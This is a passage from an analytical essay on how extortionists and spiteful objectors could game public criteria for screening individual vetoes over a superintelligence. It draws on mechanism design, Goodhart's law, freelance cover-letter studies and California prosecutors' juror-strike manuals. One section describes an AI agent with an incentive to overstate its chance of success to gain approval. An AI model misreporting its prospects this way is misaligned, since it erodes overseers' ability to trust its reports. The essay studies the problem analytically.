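# How malicious veto-holders adapt to published screening criteria

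## What is a veto over a superintelligence, and why would anyone screen it?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best human minds at practically every intellectual task. Several proposals for building one safely would make its actions depend on what people want, and some would let any single person stop it. A veto here is one person's power to block an action that would otherwise go ahead. It protects its holder, but other people may offer a lot to have it withdrawn, and someone with a grudge can use it just to keep good things from them. Designers who want the protection without the abuse may therefore add a filter, a procedure that decides which vetoes to uphold. If the filter's criteria are public, people who mean to abuse the veto can study them.

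Almost nobody has written about this exact problem. The useful evidence comes from the law, field experiments, and mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who pursue their own interests. Applying it to vetoes over a superintelligence requires inferences, some more reliable than others.

### Why give everyone a veto?

A superintelligence could defer to human choice in different ways. It could obey its owner, which would leave everyone else with nothing. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more generous approach called "coherent extrapolated volition". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that the AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and understood themselves perfectly, to whatever extent most of them would then agree. For example, it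 would stop people from being turned into paperclips, since nearly everyone would want it to, but would let them choose their own pizza toppings.

The worry starts with majority rule. In the post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg imagines a 51 percent majority who agree about everything and think it would be sort of nice, all else equal, if the AI hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible. An AI that picks whichever option beats every other in one-on-one votes would have to hurt the 49 percent, however little the majority cares. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war deters a narrow majority that only mildly wants to persecute a minority, but a majority backed by a superintelligence doesn't face that risk.

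Bargaining does not obviously fix this. In one version of Yudkowsky's scheme, a delegate for each person negotiates, knowing that a randomly chosen person will dictate the outcome if the talks fail. Cederborg pointed out that this gives power to whoever would do the most damage as dictator, and Yudkowsky agreed in a 2023 note on the Arbital page. In his example, 1 percent of people would create a hell for everybody else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. A 1 percent chance of hell then cancels the value of heaven, so the 1 percent can demand the entire future in return for doing no harm.

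An individual veto looks like the natural remedy because it doesn't require having others on your side or winning an argument with the machine. In *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, Rost (2026) contends that governance theory has always presumed that governors and governed have comparable minds. Where they don't, people may be unable to check the system's reasoning, but they can still veto its decisions.

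### Davidad's proposal

The most relevant proposal comes from David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as Davidad. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (Davidad, 2023) argues that builders of powerful AI have an ethical obligation to propose plans "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Davidad wants this to hold both by each citizen's own standards and from an impersonal view of well-being. Proposing such plans also matters practically, because engineers and governments have to be able to work together without hiding their goals.

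The method is to accept differing models and specifications from all stakeholders and then look for a Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains relative to what each would get if the talks failed. Davidad again uses a random dictator to define what happens on failure, which drew Cederborg's objection about fanatics. In a clarification now among the comments on the list, Davidad answered that the dictator may only choose among Pareto improvements over a world with no superintelligence. The dictator therefore cannot choose to hurt heretics, since that would leave them worse off than if nobody had built one.

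Davidad does not call this a veto, but it works as one. The superintelligence cannot take an action that would leave any person worse off, by that person's own account, than having no superintelligence. (The original wording, "as close as possible", is softer, but the clarification is strict.) The idea still circulates. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) uses Davidad's list to lay out the field's open problems, and *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* calls for coalitions of humans and AIs that can reach Pareto-improving agreements. Davidad's own outlook has shifted somewhat. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* describes Davidad, a programme director at ARIA, a British government research agency, as increasingly hopeful about collaborating with AI systems.

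### Who vetoes, and for what reason

People can use a veto for very different reasons. An *honest objector* vetoes an action only because it would harm them or offend a principle they hold. An *extortionist* doesn't mind the action but vetoes it to collect a side payment, meaning anything of value that a veto-holder gets for withdrawing the veto. A *spiteful objector* vetoes because they sincerely want other people to be worse off. Extortionists and spiteful objectors are the *malicious veto-holders*.

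Yudkowsky's note already distinguishes spite from extortion, since it concerns people who "genuinely and not as a negotiating tactic" prefer to ruin things for others. The same distinction underlies the counterfactual test for extortion, which is whether someone would still veto if they could never be paid. An honest objector would, but an extortionist's true answer is no, because the veto gains them nothing without a payment.

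A spiteful objector would also keep objecting with no money on offer, so this test can't catch them. A designer needs a further criterion about the content of the objection. A participant in the forum debate on Davidad's proposal suggested that nobody may reject an action because it makes Dave happier, but people may reject it if Dave will crack his knuckles and the noise will make them unhappy. The same participant cited survey figures suggesting that spite is not rare. More than 16 percent of respondents agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. The true share may be far lower, since agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire has no consequences, but one spiteful person with a veto is enough to block an action.

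The test also fails to catch someone who exaggerates a real but mild objection to raise the price of dropping it. This person passes because they would veto even without any prospect of payment, and the test checks only whether an objection exists, not how serious it is.

Any filter built on these distinctions has three parts. The first is the evidence it uses, which could be stated reasons, past conduct, demands for payment or, with a sufficiently capable AI, a model of the person's mind. The second is a rule for upholding or rejecting the veto based on that evidence. The third is the consequence of rejection, which determines what a malicious veto-holder risks by trying. At a minimum, the action goes ahead over the objection, but the designers might add a fine or the loss of future vetoes.

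### Twenty cakes

The forum debate also produced a small worked example. An AI can make twenty cakes for ten people. Nine of them care only about how much cake they get. The tenth is a fanatic who regards the others as heretics, and who counts his own cakes and then subtracts everyone else's. (He would also enjoy seeing them tortured, but the Pareto rule excludes that.)

If the fanatic gets *x* cakes and the others share the rest, he values the deal at *x* − (20 − *x*), or 2*x* − 20. This is negative whenever *x* is below ten, so he blocks any deal that gives him fewer than ten cakes. An equal split of two cakes each is worth 2 − 18 = −16 to him, so he would rather there were no cakes at all. The commenter's solution was to give him eleven cakes and the other nine people one each. He values that deal at 2, so everyone gains compared with having no cakes.

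The fanatic's eleven cakes follow from Davidad's bargaining rule. If the talks fail and the lottery picks one of the nine ordinary people, that person takes ten cakes and must leave ten for the fanatic, who would otherwise be worse off. If the lottery picks the fanatic, he takes all twenty. On average, the fanatic can expect 9/10 × 10 + 1/10 × 20 = 11 cakes, and each of the others 1/10 × 10 = 1. No division of the twenty cakes gives either side more without giving the other less, so the bargain settles there. If all ten had been ordinary people, the same rule would have given each of them two cakes.

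An ordinary person who likes cake and bears no grudge would gain by imitating the fanatic. Honesty would get him two cakes, while a successful imitation would get him eleven, with the nine extra cakes coming from the nine other people, one from each. He is an extortionist in the strict sense, because he would happily accept the equal split if he had no prospect of extra cake. This is awkward for a proposal meant to let people cooperate without hiding their goals, because the rule accepts people's values as they submit them and rewards false ones.

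The commenter considered a single fanatic. With two, real or feigned, no deal is possible. Each must have at least half of all the cakes, so the only possible split gives them ten apiece and the other eight people nothing. By the values on record, both fanatics are exactly as well off with ten cakes as with none, so nobody gains and the AI has no improvement to carry out. Suppose ten ordinary people decide separately whether to pretend. A pretender gains nine cakes if nobody else pretends and loses one cake if exactly one other person does. The expected gain and loss balance when each person pretends with probability one half. The chance that no more than one of the ten pretends is then 11 in 1,024, so about 99 times in 100 nobody gets any cake. Real people might coordinate better or lie less, but the toy case gives some idea of why a designer would not want to leave vetoes unscreened, even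 setting aside the claim that two sincere fanatics with incompatible demands would block everything.

With a perfect filter, the pretender fails and everyone gets two cakes. This does him no wrong by Davidad's standard, because he prefers two cakes to none. But rejecting the real fanatic leaves him at −16 by his own preferences, which is worse than if there were no superintelligence. The proposal was meant to guarantee that this would happen to nobody. Filtering out extortion is compatible with that guarantee, but filtering out spite breaks it for some people, so the filter's designers need a separate argument for why those people's preferences should not count.

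### What the pretender learns from the rulebook

Suppose the designers announce that a veto stands if the person would keep it up with no payment on offer. The pretender now knows to say that he would, and his word is the only evidence, because nobody can watch what he would do in a world without payments. Suppose the designers also announce that resentment of other people's cake does not count but that a real nuisance does. The pretender then drops the fanatic's speech and complains that the noise of nine neighbours eating distresses him so much that only nine extra cakes could make up for it. The real fanatic can read the same criteria and make the same complaint. Publication also helps honest objectors by telling them which facts to bring, which is a serious reason to publish, but it gives the pretender and the fanatic the same list of acceptable reasons.

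Publishing the criteria raises the pretender's chance of getting past the filter but doesn't change the nine cakes he stands to gain or the penalty if he fails. Let *p* be that chance and *k* the penalty in cakes. Pretending is worthwhile when 9*p* is greater than *k*(1 − *p*). If rejection carries no penalty, any chance is worth taking. If the penalty is nine cakes, he needs better than even odds.

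The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this happens, three of which need no adversary. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases may fail in extreme ones, and the regulator's own intervention may break the link between the measure and the goal. A filter on vetoes would suffer from all three even if everyone told the truth. For example, it could reject honest people who explain themselves badly.

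In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, the one that matters for pretenders, a measure fails because an agent with its own goals acts after seeing which measure the regulator has chosen. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the regulator's measure is the true goal plus something extraneous, *X*. The agent selects for cases in which *X* and its own goal are high together. This doesn't help the agent over the whole range of cases, but it does among those that pass the regulator's threshold, because the threshold favours high values of *X*. The regulator's own selection therefore ends up serving the agent. The paper does not discuss vetoes, but if the model is applied to them, the true goal is to find the people whom the action would really harm, and *X* is everything else that makes an objection convincing, such as fluency, coaching and the approved vocabulary. A filter that upholds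 the most convincing objections will uphold many that are merely high in *X*.

Manheim and Garrabrant treat incentives separately, calling their effect the "cobra effect". The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. The fanatic's extra cakes similarly were meant to compensate a rare and stubborn person, but they also reward anyone who can pass for one.

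Gaming can make a filter useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing too hard on a measure does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that which form occurs depends on the gap between measure and goal, especially on how often that gap is enormous. Their theorem is about optimising a measure, not screening people, so the parallel is loose, but both outcomes are easy to imagine here. If every pretender learns to pass, the designers are no better off than they were without a filter. If pretenders rehearse and honest objectors do not, the filter may reject the honest objectors it was meant to protect and uphold the pretenders' vetoes.

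How far things go in that direction depends on the manipulation cost, which is what a person must give up to change a feature that the filter observes. In the cake example, a pretender who was sure of success would give up as many as nine cakes for the disguise. Twenty years of strict religious observance would be a greater sacrifice than that for most people, but a well-written paragraph about one's principles takes only an evening.

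## Can stated reasons separate honest vetoes from malicious ones?

If stating a reason takes no effort, a published filter that relies on stated reasons cannot separate honest people from malicious ones at all, and the proof takes only a few lines. This case is a sensible starting point because a language model can now write in seconds a statement of principles that would once have taken a pretender an evening. The result no longer holds if lying takes substantial effort or carries a penalty, if some people hold evidence that others lack, or if somebody checks the claims. Economists have studied all three exceptions, and each helps a filter on vetoes less than it first seems to.

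### When reasons cost nothing

Suppose a veto-holder sends a message *m*, which could be anything from one word to a long sworn statement, and the filter upholds the veto with probability *q*(*m*). The criteria are public, so everyone knows *q*. Let *v* be the value of a successful veto to its holder. For an honest objector, *v* is the harm or offence avoided; for a spiteful objector, it is the satisfaction of seeing others go without; and for an extortionist, it is the side payment, which they get only if the veto has real force. If messages are free and a rejected veto carries no penalty, sending *m* has an expected value of *q*(*m*) × *v*.

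People differ in *v*, but *v* multiplies every message's chances equally, so it doesn't affect which message is best. Anyone with a positive *v* should send the message with the highest *q*. Honest and malicious people therefore send the same message, or different messages that do equally well, and their vetoes pass equally often. Economists call this pooling, and it means that the two kinds of people can't be told apart by their behaviour.

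Suppose a filter upholds 95 percent of vetoes that cite a danger to health, 60 percent of those that cite religion and 5 percent of those that cite nothing. Everyone will cite health, and the filter will uphold 95 percent of all vetoes. If one veto in ten was malicious to begin with, one in ten of the upheld vetoes is malicious too. The designers could have had the same result by ignoring the reasons and rejecting one veto in twenty at random. (They would do at least as well to uphold everything or reject everything. With one malicious veto in ten, upholding everything is better unless a malicious veto that stands does more than nine times as much damage as an honest one that fails.)

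The derivation assumes that nobody minds lying. Many people do, and this makes the filter work worse. A devout person who refuses to invent a health complaint passes 60 percent of the time, while an extortionist willing to invent one passes 95 percent of the time. People who are honest about their reasons probably also tend to have honest motives. If so, the filter does the most harm to the people its designers wanted to protect.

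### Asking people outright

The revelation principle, a well-known theorem in mechanism design, might seem to solve this problem. According to the theorem, designers can reproduce any outcome that a procedure produces when people respond to it in their own interest. They can do this by asking people directly what they want and know, under rules that make telling the truth each person's best choice. Economists call such rules incentive-compatible.

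The proof starts with an elaborate procedure, with essays, interviews and appeals, in which every kind of person has found their best strategy. The procedure is then replaced with a machine. People tell it what kind of person they are, and it plays that kind's strategy for them. Lying would only make the machine play another kind's strategy. People could have used that strategy in the original procedure and would have done no better, so they have no reason to lie to the machine.

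So designers can always find a truthful version of any outcome that was already possible, but they gain no new outcomes. Suppose they ask veto-holders whether they are extortionists, and uphold the veto with probability *q*<sub>H</sub> if they deny it and *q*<sub>E</sub> if they confess. An extortionist will confess only if *q*<sub>E</sub> is at least as high as *q*<sub>H</sub>, while an honest objector will deny it only if *q*<sub>H</sub> is at least as high as *q*<sub>E</sub>. Both conditions hold only when the two probabilities are equal, so a truthful filter exists, but its decisions can't depend on the answers. The theorem therefore extends the no-separation result to every procedure built on free messages, including long interviews with clever follow-up questions.

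Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) reach the same conclusion in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, which studies an organisation that has one prize to give away and can pay to investigate the candidates. If an investigation cannot check some part of what a candidate knows, the organisation can get a truthful report of that part only by making the candidate indifferent between all possible reports. The report then cannot affect who wins, so the organisation may as well not ask for it. A veto-holder's motive looks very much like this kind of uncheckable information.

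### Signals that cost something

The economist Michael Spence described the classic solution to pooling in 1973. Employers cannot see ability, but able people can earn a signal such as a diploma with less effort than others. Anyone could improve their prospects by earning one, but if the requirement is set at the right level, only able people find it worth the effort. The diploma then distinguishes them even if they learned nothing useful while earning it.

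A filter could likewise demand some ordeal from anyone who casts a veto, such as weeks of hearings. Let *s* be the size of the ordeal, and let each unit of it cost an honest objector *a*<sub>H</sub> and a malicious one *a*<sub>M</sub>. Honest objectors go through with it if *a*<sub>H</sub>*s* is no more than *v*<sub>H</sub>, the value of the veto to them. Malicious ones stay away if *a*<sub>M</sub>*s* is more than *v*<sub>M</sub>. An ordeal that does both exists only if

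*a*<sub>M</sub> / *a*<sub>H</sub> > *v*<sub>M</sub> / *v*<sub>H</sub>.

In the simplest version of Spence's job market, everyone seeks the same wage, so any difference in the cost of signalling can separate them. Vetoes are harder to screen because the gains differ. If an honest objector would lose two cakes and an extortionist stands to gain nine, the ordeal must cost the extortionist more than four and a half times as much as it costs the objector. If it costs everyone the same, as a filing fee of three cakes would, the honest objector gives up and the extortionist pays. The sincere fanatic in the cake example would pay even more, because he values the difference between his eleven cakes and an equal split at 18.

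Ben-Porath and colleagues also mention in passing that if investigation is a burden, candidates who value the prize more will put up with more of it. This is harmless where the keenest candidate is also the most deserving. It also works in the designers' favour when an honest objector would lose their life or home if the action went ahead and an extortionist could hope for only a modest payment. But the amount an extortionist can collect depends on how much other people want the action, and they could want it a great deal if it is one of the actions a superintelligence would be most useful for.

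The designers therefore need a signal that honest people can give much more easily than malicious ones. Past conduct, such as long religious observance, is the obvious candidate. A believer kept it up for their own reasons and can easily show the record, whereas an extortionist would have had to start years ago. But recent converts have no record, and neither does anyone whose principle has never come up before. Some people also find it easier than others to adapt to a published rule, for reasons unrelated to honesty. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) surveys this subject.

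### How cover letters lost their value

Language models have provided a large natural test of what happens when a message that used to take effort becomes easy to write. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 small coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. Workers apply for these jobs with a price and a short letter, and the jobs drew about 2.7 million applications. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score letters from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely each one engaged with the particular job. If a letter nearly copied the same worker's other letters, they gave it no credit for tailoring.

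Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $25.67 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By the spring and summer of 2024 it was worth only $14.85. The weight that employers gave to each point of the score fell by almost two thirds. (The dollar figure fell less because the scores had become more spread out.)

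The reason for the decline matters for vetoes. The early letters were informative because they took some effort, though not much, since half of the applications took less than 42 seconds. Workers who spent longer wrote better-tailored letters and were also more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. After the platform introduced its own AI writing tool, letters written with it scored 11.88 on average, against 5.16 in the earlier period, and the more time a worker had spent on one, the lower it tended to score. Tailoring stopped predicting who would do the job well, and although effort still predicted it, employers could no longer judge effort from the letter.

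To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Without letters, workers compete mostly on price, which puts abler workers at a disadvantage because they tend to have higher costs. These figures are a model's estimates for a complete breakdown, which no one observed.

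In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same platform after the tool's launch in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks, the private conversations that employers open with promising applicants, fell by 52 percent. The drop came within a month and also affected workers who had written their letters without the tool, since employers could not tell which letters those were. Employers gave more weight to workers' records on the platform, which are harder to fake, and Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of people hired or jobs completed. The market coped because employers had these records. A filter on vetoes would have less evidence to use, since most veto-holders would be first-timers and no one would have rated their sincerity.

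Making writing easier does not always help pretenders most. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, and asked employers and investors to judge how expert the writers were. Access to ChatGPT raised the judges' errors by 4 to 9 percent overall. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, it made the judges more accurate, because it helped real experts more than people who were bluffing. In Cowgill and colleagues' model, whether AI help makes judges more accurate depends on whether it mainly helps those who have the quality the judge is looking for. It seems more common for the help to favor those who lack that quality. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved the letters of weaker applicants most.

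A language model might help honest veto-holders more than malicious ones, but only when the objection depends on facts that a pretender doesn't know. For example, an honest objector with a real injury and poor schooling might gain more from the model than a pretender who has no injury to describe. Honest objectors have no such advantage when they only have to profess a good motive, because that takes no special knowledge.

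### Evidence that only some people hold

A document differs from a statement if only some people can produce it. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986) and Jesse Bull and Joel Watson's *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (2007) are standard treatments of this idea, using models in which what people can submit depends on who they are. If every honest objector has a certain document and no malicious veto-holder can get one, requiring it separates the two groups perfectly, and publishing the criteria does no harm.

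It is hard to find a document that separates honest vetoes from malicious ones. Suppose a superintelligence plans a reservoir that will flood a valley, and vetoes require a title deed to a house there. The deed is evidence that the reservoir would harm its owner, which only partly overlaps with whether the owner's veto is honest. Requiring it excludes a stranger hoping for a payment and someone who only wants to keep the towns downstream thirsty. It does not exclude a resident who would be delighted to move but vetoes the reservoir to be paid for withdrawing. It also excludes a person in a distant city who sincerely believes that the river is sacred.

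A letter demanding money can prove that a veto-holder is an extortionist, but no document can prove that an honest objector would never have taken money. A filter can reject vetoes that come with a written demand, but once its designers publish that criterion, extortionists will make their demands orally.

Green and Laffont showed that the revelation principle can fail when people differ in what they are able to claim. Take three neighbours of a planned factory. Ann would not suffer, Ben would get headaches and Cara would have severe asthma attacks. Ann can fake headaches but not asthma. Ben has slightly weak lungs and could pass for an asthmatic if he exaggerated. The designers want to uphold Ben's and Cara's vetoes and reject Ann's. If they accept headaches as a reason, Ann will claim headaches. If they accept only asthma, Cara passes, Ben passes by exaggerating, and Ann fails.

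The rule separates Ben from Ann perfectly, but only because Ben lies. No rule under which everyone tells the truth could do as well, since any rule that upholds Ben's veto when he reports headaches must also uphold Ann's when she copies him. A strict published standard may therefore keep out complete fabricators by relying on people with real but moderate complaints to exaggerate them. It then rejects the veto of anyone in Ben's position who is too scrupulous to exaggerate.

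### Checks and penalties

If honest people cannot prove their claims unaided, the designers can investigate. The ordinary revelation principle does not cover procedures with investigations, but Ben-Porath and colleagues proved a version for the kind they study. Designers using that kind of procedure can therefore still limit their search for the best rule to those that make truth-telling worthwhile.

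*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) presents the model closest to the veto case. A decision-maker must choose between a new policy and the status quo without using payments, but can check any participant's claim at a cost. In the best procedure, participants with little to say vote for or against and receive a standard weight. Those who want more weight must make a specific claim, and the decision-maker checks every claim that decides the outcome. If a claim is false, the liar gets the opposite of what they wanted. If the checks are perfect, no further punishment is necessary, because they catch every lie that would have changed the result.

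Checking only the decisive claims reduces the number of checks when many people vote. It avoids few checks on vetoes, because a lone veto is always decisive. But when two people veto the same action, neither veto is decisive, since the other would block the action anyway, so neither is checked. Erlanson and Kleiner give an example of this problem with votes. One exaggerated claim triggers a check, but when a second person also exaggerates, neither claim is decisive, so nobody checks either and the false claims prevail. Two extortionists could avoid checks in the same way, so a filter on vetoes would have to check even those that look redundant.

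Real checks also miss some lies. Suppose a check exposes a lie with probability *p*, and the only penalty is that the claim fails. When people tell the truth, let the best-treated claim succeed with probability *b* and the worst-treated with probability *w*. Someone with the worst-treated claim could make the best-treated one instead, and the lie would succeed with probability *b*(1 − *p*) even if the filter checked everyone. To keep that person truthful, *w* must be at least *b*(1 − *p*), so *b* can be at most *w*/(1 − *p*). If checks expose one lie in ten, the best-treated claims can succeed at most 1.11 times as often as the worst-treated. A filter that upholds 90 percent of vetoes with excellent reasons would have to uphold at least 81 percent of those with terrible ones. With no checks, both kinds of claim must succeed equally often, which is the no-separation result.

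Larger penalties loosen this limit. A pretender in the cake example gains nine cakes if his lie succeeds. If the filter catches him 10 percent of the time and fines him *k* cakes, lying gains him 0.9 × 9 − 0.1*k* cakes on average, which stops being positive once *k* reaches 81. Ben-Porath and colleagues derive the general relationship: when the fine for lying is worth *F* prizes, false claims need to be checked only 1/(1 + *F*) of the time. In the cake example, the 81-cake fine is worth nine prizes, so the required rate is 10 percent.

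The filter will sometimes condemn honest people. Suppose it wrongly condemns 2 percent of honest vetoes. An honest objector whose veto is worth *v* cakes then expects 0.98*v* − 0.02 × 81, or 0.98*v* − 1.62. This is negative if *v* is below about 1.65, so anyone with a milder objection does better to keep quiet. The calculation also averages the loss to 1.62 cakes per objector, although in practice two honest objectors in every hundred lose 81 cakes each and the others lose nothing. People who dread a loss that large will stay silent over larger harms too.

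The table below repeats the calculation for other rates of detection and error, always with a lie that would gain nine cakes.

| Share of liars the filter catches | Smallest penalty that deters lying | Honest vetoes it also deters, if the filter condemns 2% of them | The same, if it condemns 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 891 cakes | worth under 18.2 cakes | worth under 99 cakes |
| 10% | 81 cakes | worth under 1.65 cakes | worth under 9 cakes |
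| 50% | 9 cakes | worth under 0.18 cakes | worth under 1 cake |
| 90% | 1 cake | worth under 0.02 cakes | worth under 0.11 cakes |

If the filter condemns honest people as often as it catches liars, say 10 percent of the time for both, a penalty that deters the liar also deters every honest objector who has less at stake than the liar has to gain. The check then does not help tell the two apart and works like the filing fee. If the filter condemns honest people more often than liars, the penalty also keeps out some honest objectors who have more at stake than the liar. A heavy penalty can make up for a filter that rarely catches liars, but only if the filter condemns honest people even less often.

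Heavy penalties may also be unavailable. The example has only twenty cakes, so a penalty of 81 is impossible. Davidad's Pareto rule lowers the limit further. A pretender's honest share is two cakes and he would have none without the superintelligence, so the designers can take at most two from him. A penalty of two cakes deters a lie worth nine only if the filter catches at least nine liars in eleven, or about 82 percent. The guarantee that made vetoes attractive thus rules out the penalties that would make occasional checks sufficient. Rules that reduce what a veto-holder can extract would make the problem easier, because the necessary penalty is proportional to the gain.

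When penalties are limited, the best procedure may deliberately let some undeserving people through. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) consider a prize whose winner faces only a limited punishment if their claim proves false. With many candidates, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then picks a winner at random. Weaker candidates are less tempted to lie because they have some chance of winning anyway. The corresponding rule for vetoes would uphold some vetoes with openly poor reasons, so that fewer people pretend to have good ones.

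All of this assumes that there is a fact to check. Erlanson and Kleiner present verification as a method for "hard facts", which they contrast with preferences that an outsider normally cannot look up. An investigator can establish that a factory would trigger someone's asthma, so verification should work tolerably well against people who invent injuries. But a resident of the valley who wants money has a real house, and confirming this tells the investigator nothing about the motive. The believer in the sacred river has a sincere objection but no injury to confirm. A designer who wants to protect principled objections must therefore either let them pass unchecked, which also lets pretenders through, or give them less weight than injuries.

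### Reasons that later events can test

Some stated reasons, such as "This will make me ill", are forecasts, and later events could show how accurate they were. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses such reports, mainly through the case of an AI agent that states how likely its plan is to succeed. This statement is used to decide whether the agent may go ahead, and is scored for accuracy once the result is known. Because approval is valuable, the agent has a reason to overstate its chances, and truthful reporting is assured in general only if approval does not depend on the report. So far this resembles the no-separation result.

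But Lovén and Tarkoma also show that a published cut-off can sort people perfectly even though their reports are false. In their running example, the principal wants to approve everyone whose true probability is at least 40 percent. A person who misreports loses the square of the exaggeration and gains 0.09 from approval. Someone at exactly 40 percent is willing to exaggerate by 30 points, since 0.3 squared is 0.09, but someone at 39 percent would need 31 points and would lose more than they gain. The principal anticipates this exaggeration, as in the example of Ben and his lungs, and sets the bar at 70 percent. Everyone between 40 and 70 percent then reports 70, nobody below 40 exaggerates, and the same people are approved as if the principal had known the truth.

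A veto filter could use this approach for forecasts of harm, but the calculation uses the same gain from approval for everyone. An extortionist who values success at 0.25 instead of 0.09 would find it worthwhile to exaggerate by 50 percentage points, and could then clear the bar with only a 20 percent chance of harm. A more basic problem is that a successful veto stops the action, so nobody finds out whether it would have made the objector ill. To keep the scores meaningful, the designers would have to let some randomly chosen vetoed actions go ahead, leaving the honest objectors in those cases unprotected. There is also no later event that could be used to score an objector's claim that they would keep up the veto without any prospect of payment.

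## What happened when courts screened lawyers' vetoes of jurors?

A peremptory strike lets a lawyer veto a prospective juror without giving a reason. American courts have screened these strikes under public criteria since 1978, and some of the lawyers who used them wrote down how to get them past the screening. Lawyers can also challenge a juror "for cause", but then they must persuade the judge that the juror could not be fair. Each side gets a fixed number of peremptory strikes. *SB 645* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of a bill on jury selection, lists the state's limits as twenty when the defendant could face death or life in prison, ten in most other criminal trials and six in minor ones.

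Lawyers long used these strikes to keep Black people off juries. In *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges*, McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues quote the Alabama supreme court's 1963 remark that Black citizens were commonly in the pool for a trial but that lawyers always struck them. A court that wants to stop this has the same difficulty as a filter on vetoes. Lawyers may legally strike jurors, but not because of race, and only the lawyer knows the reason for a strike.

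### The test in Batson v. Kentucky

In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that striking jurors because of their race violates the Constitution, and it set out a three-step test. The lawyer who objects to a strike must first point to facts that suggest discrimination, such as a run of strikes against Black jurors. The lawyer who made the strike must then give a race-neutral reason. Finally, the judge decides whether the objecting lawyer has proved that the juror was struck because of race. If the judge finds the reason credible, the strike stands. California's courts had adopted a very similar procedure in 1978.

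*The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race* (Halper and Kashner, 2024) cites Justice Stephen Breyer's complaint that a neutral reason need not be "persuasive, or even plausible" to pass the second step. A lawyer whose reason fails at the third step loses very little, because the judge just seats the juror or starts the selection again. An appeal court might later overturn a conviction, which would be a loss for the prosecutor, but this seldom happens. The lawyer's incentive is much like the pretender's in the cake example when rejection carries no penalty, where any chance of success is worth taking.

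Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the ruling but predicted that it would fail. He expected prosecutors to produce neutral reasons easily and judges to be poorly placed to second-guess them. He also pointed out that the test did nothing about prejudice that lawyers don't recognise in themselves. He wrote that discrimination would end "only by eliminating peremptory challenges entirely".

### The lists of accepted reasons

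Appeal courts published an opinion each time they accepted a prosecutor's reason for striking a juror, so other prosecutors could reuse it. *Whitewashing the Jury Box* (Semel, Downard and colleagues, 2020) examined training materials from prosecutors' offices in 15 California counties, dating from 1990 to 2019. One guide listed 77 race-neutral reasons over almost 30 single-spaced pages. A prosecutor could use it to strike a juror for having too much or too little education, for having too many or too few ties to the community, and for having served on a jury that acquitted or never having served. Another manual gave 16 reasons and a further 18 about demeanour, with citations to the rulings that had upheld them. A two-page sheet with 32 reasons seems to have been meant for quick reference in court. Trainers in Los Angeles told prosecutors to bring a list of justifications that appeal courts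 had upheld, and to "bite your tongue" if their real reasons sounded bogus.

A list that includes both too much education and too little gives a reason to strike almost anyone. This allows pooling, in which a prosecutor with an honest worry about a juror and one who wants no Black jurors can give the same reason.

Judges could also compare the struck juror with those the prosecutor kept. If a prosecutor says he struck a Black woman because she rents her home, the defence can point to a white renter he left on the jury. Trainers in several counties therefore recommended giving many reasons at once, which makes a match harder to find. Suppose a prosecutor has kept twelve white jurors, and each reason he might give applies to a third of them, independently of the others. If he gives one reason, the defence can expect to find four white jurors to whom it also applies. If he gives four, the expected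 number who match on all of them is 12 × (1/3)<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.15, and the chance of finding even one is about one in seven.

Judges could also look for a pattern across strikes. The state's association of prosecutors advised its members to leave at least one juror from each affected group on the jury where possible, to create a record that would justify their strikes. It also advised them to use an early strike on the juror they most disliked, before the defence had enough examples to object. The Supreme Court was not persuaded by a similar tactic in *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), where a prosecutor had struck ten of eleven Black jurors and accepted the last one. But California courts often treated a remaining juror from the group as evidence of good faith.

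These manuals are unusually direct evidence of people adapting to published criteria, because their writers explain the purpose of each step. The manuals don't show how many prosecutors followed the advice. Semel and colleagues were arguing for reform and wrote for a Berkeley law clinic that represents people facing execution, but they acknowledge that a prosecutor who uses a list is not necessarily discriminating on purpose.

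### What the low reversal rates measure

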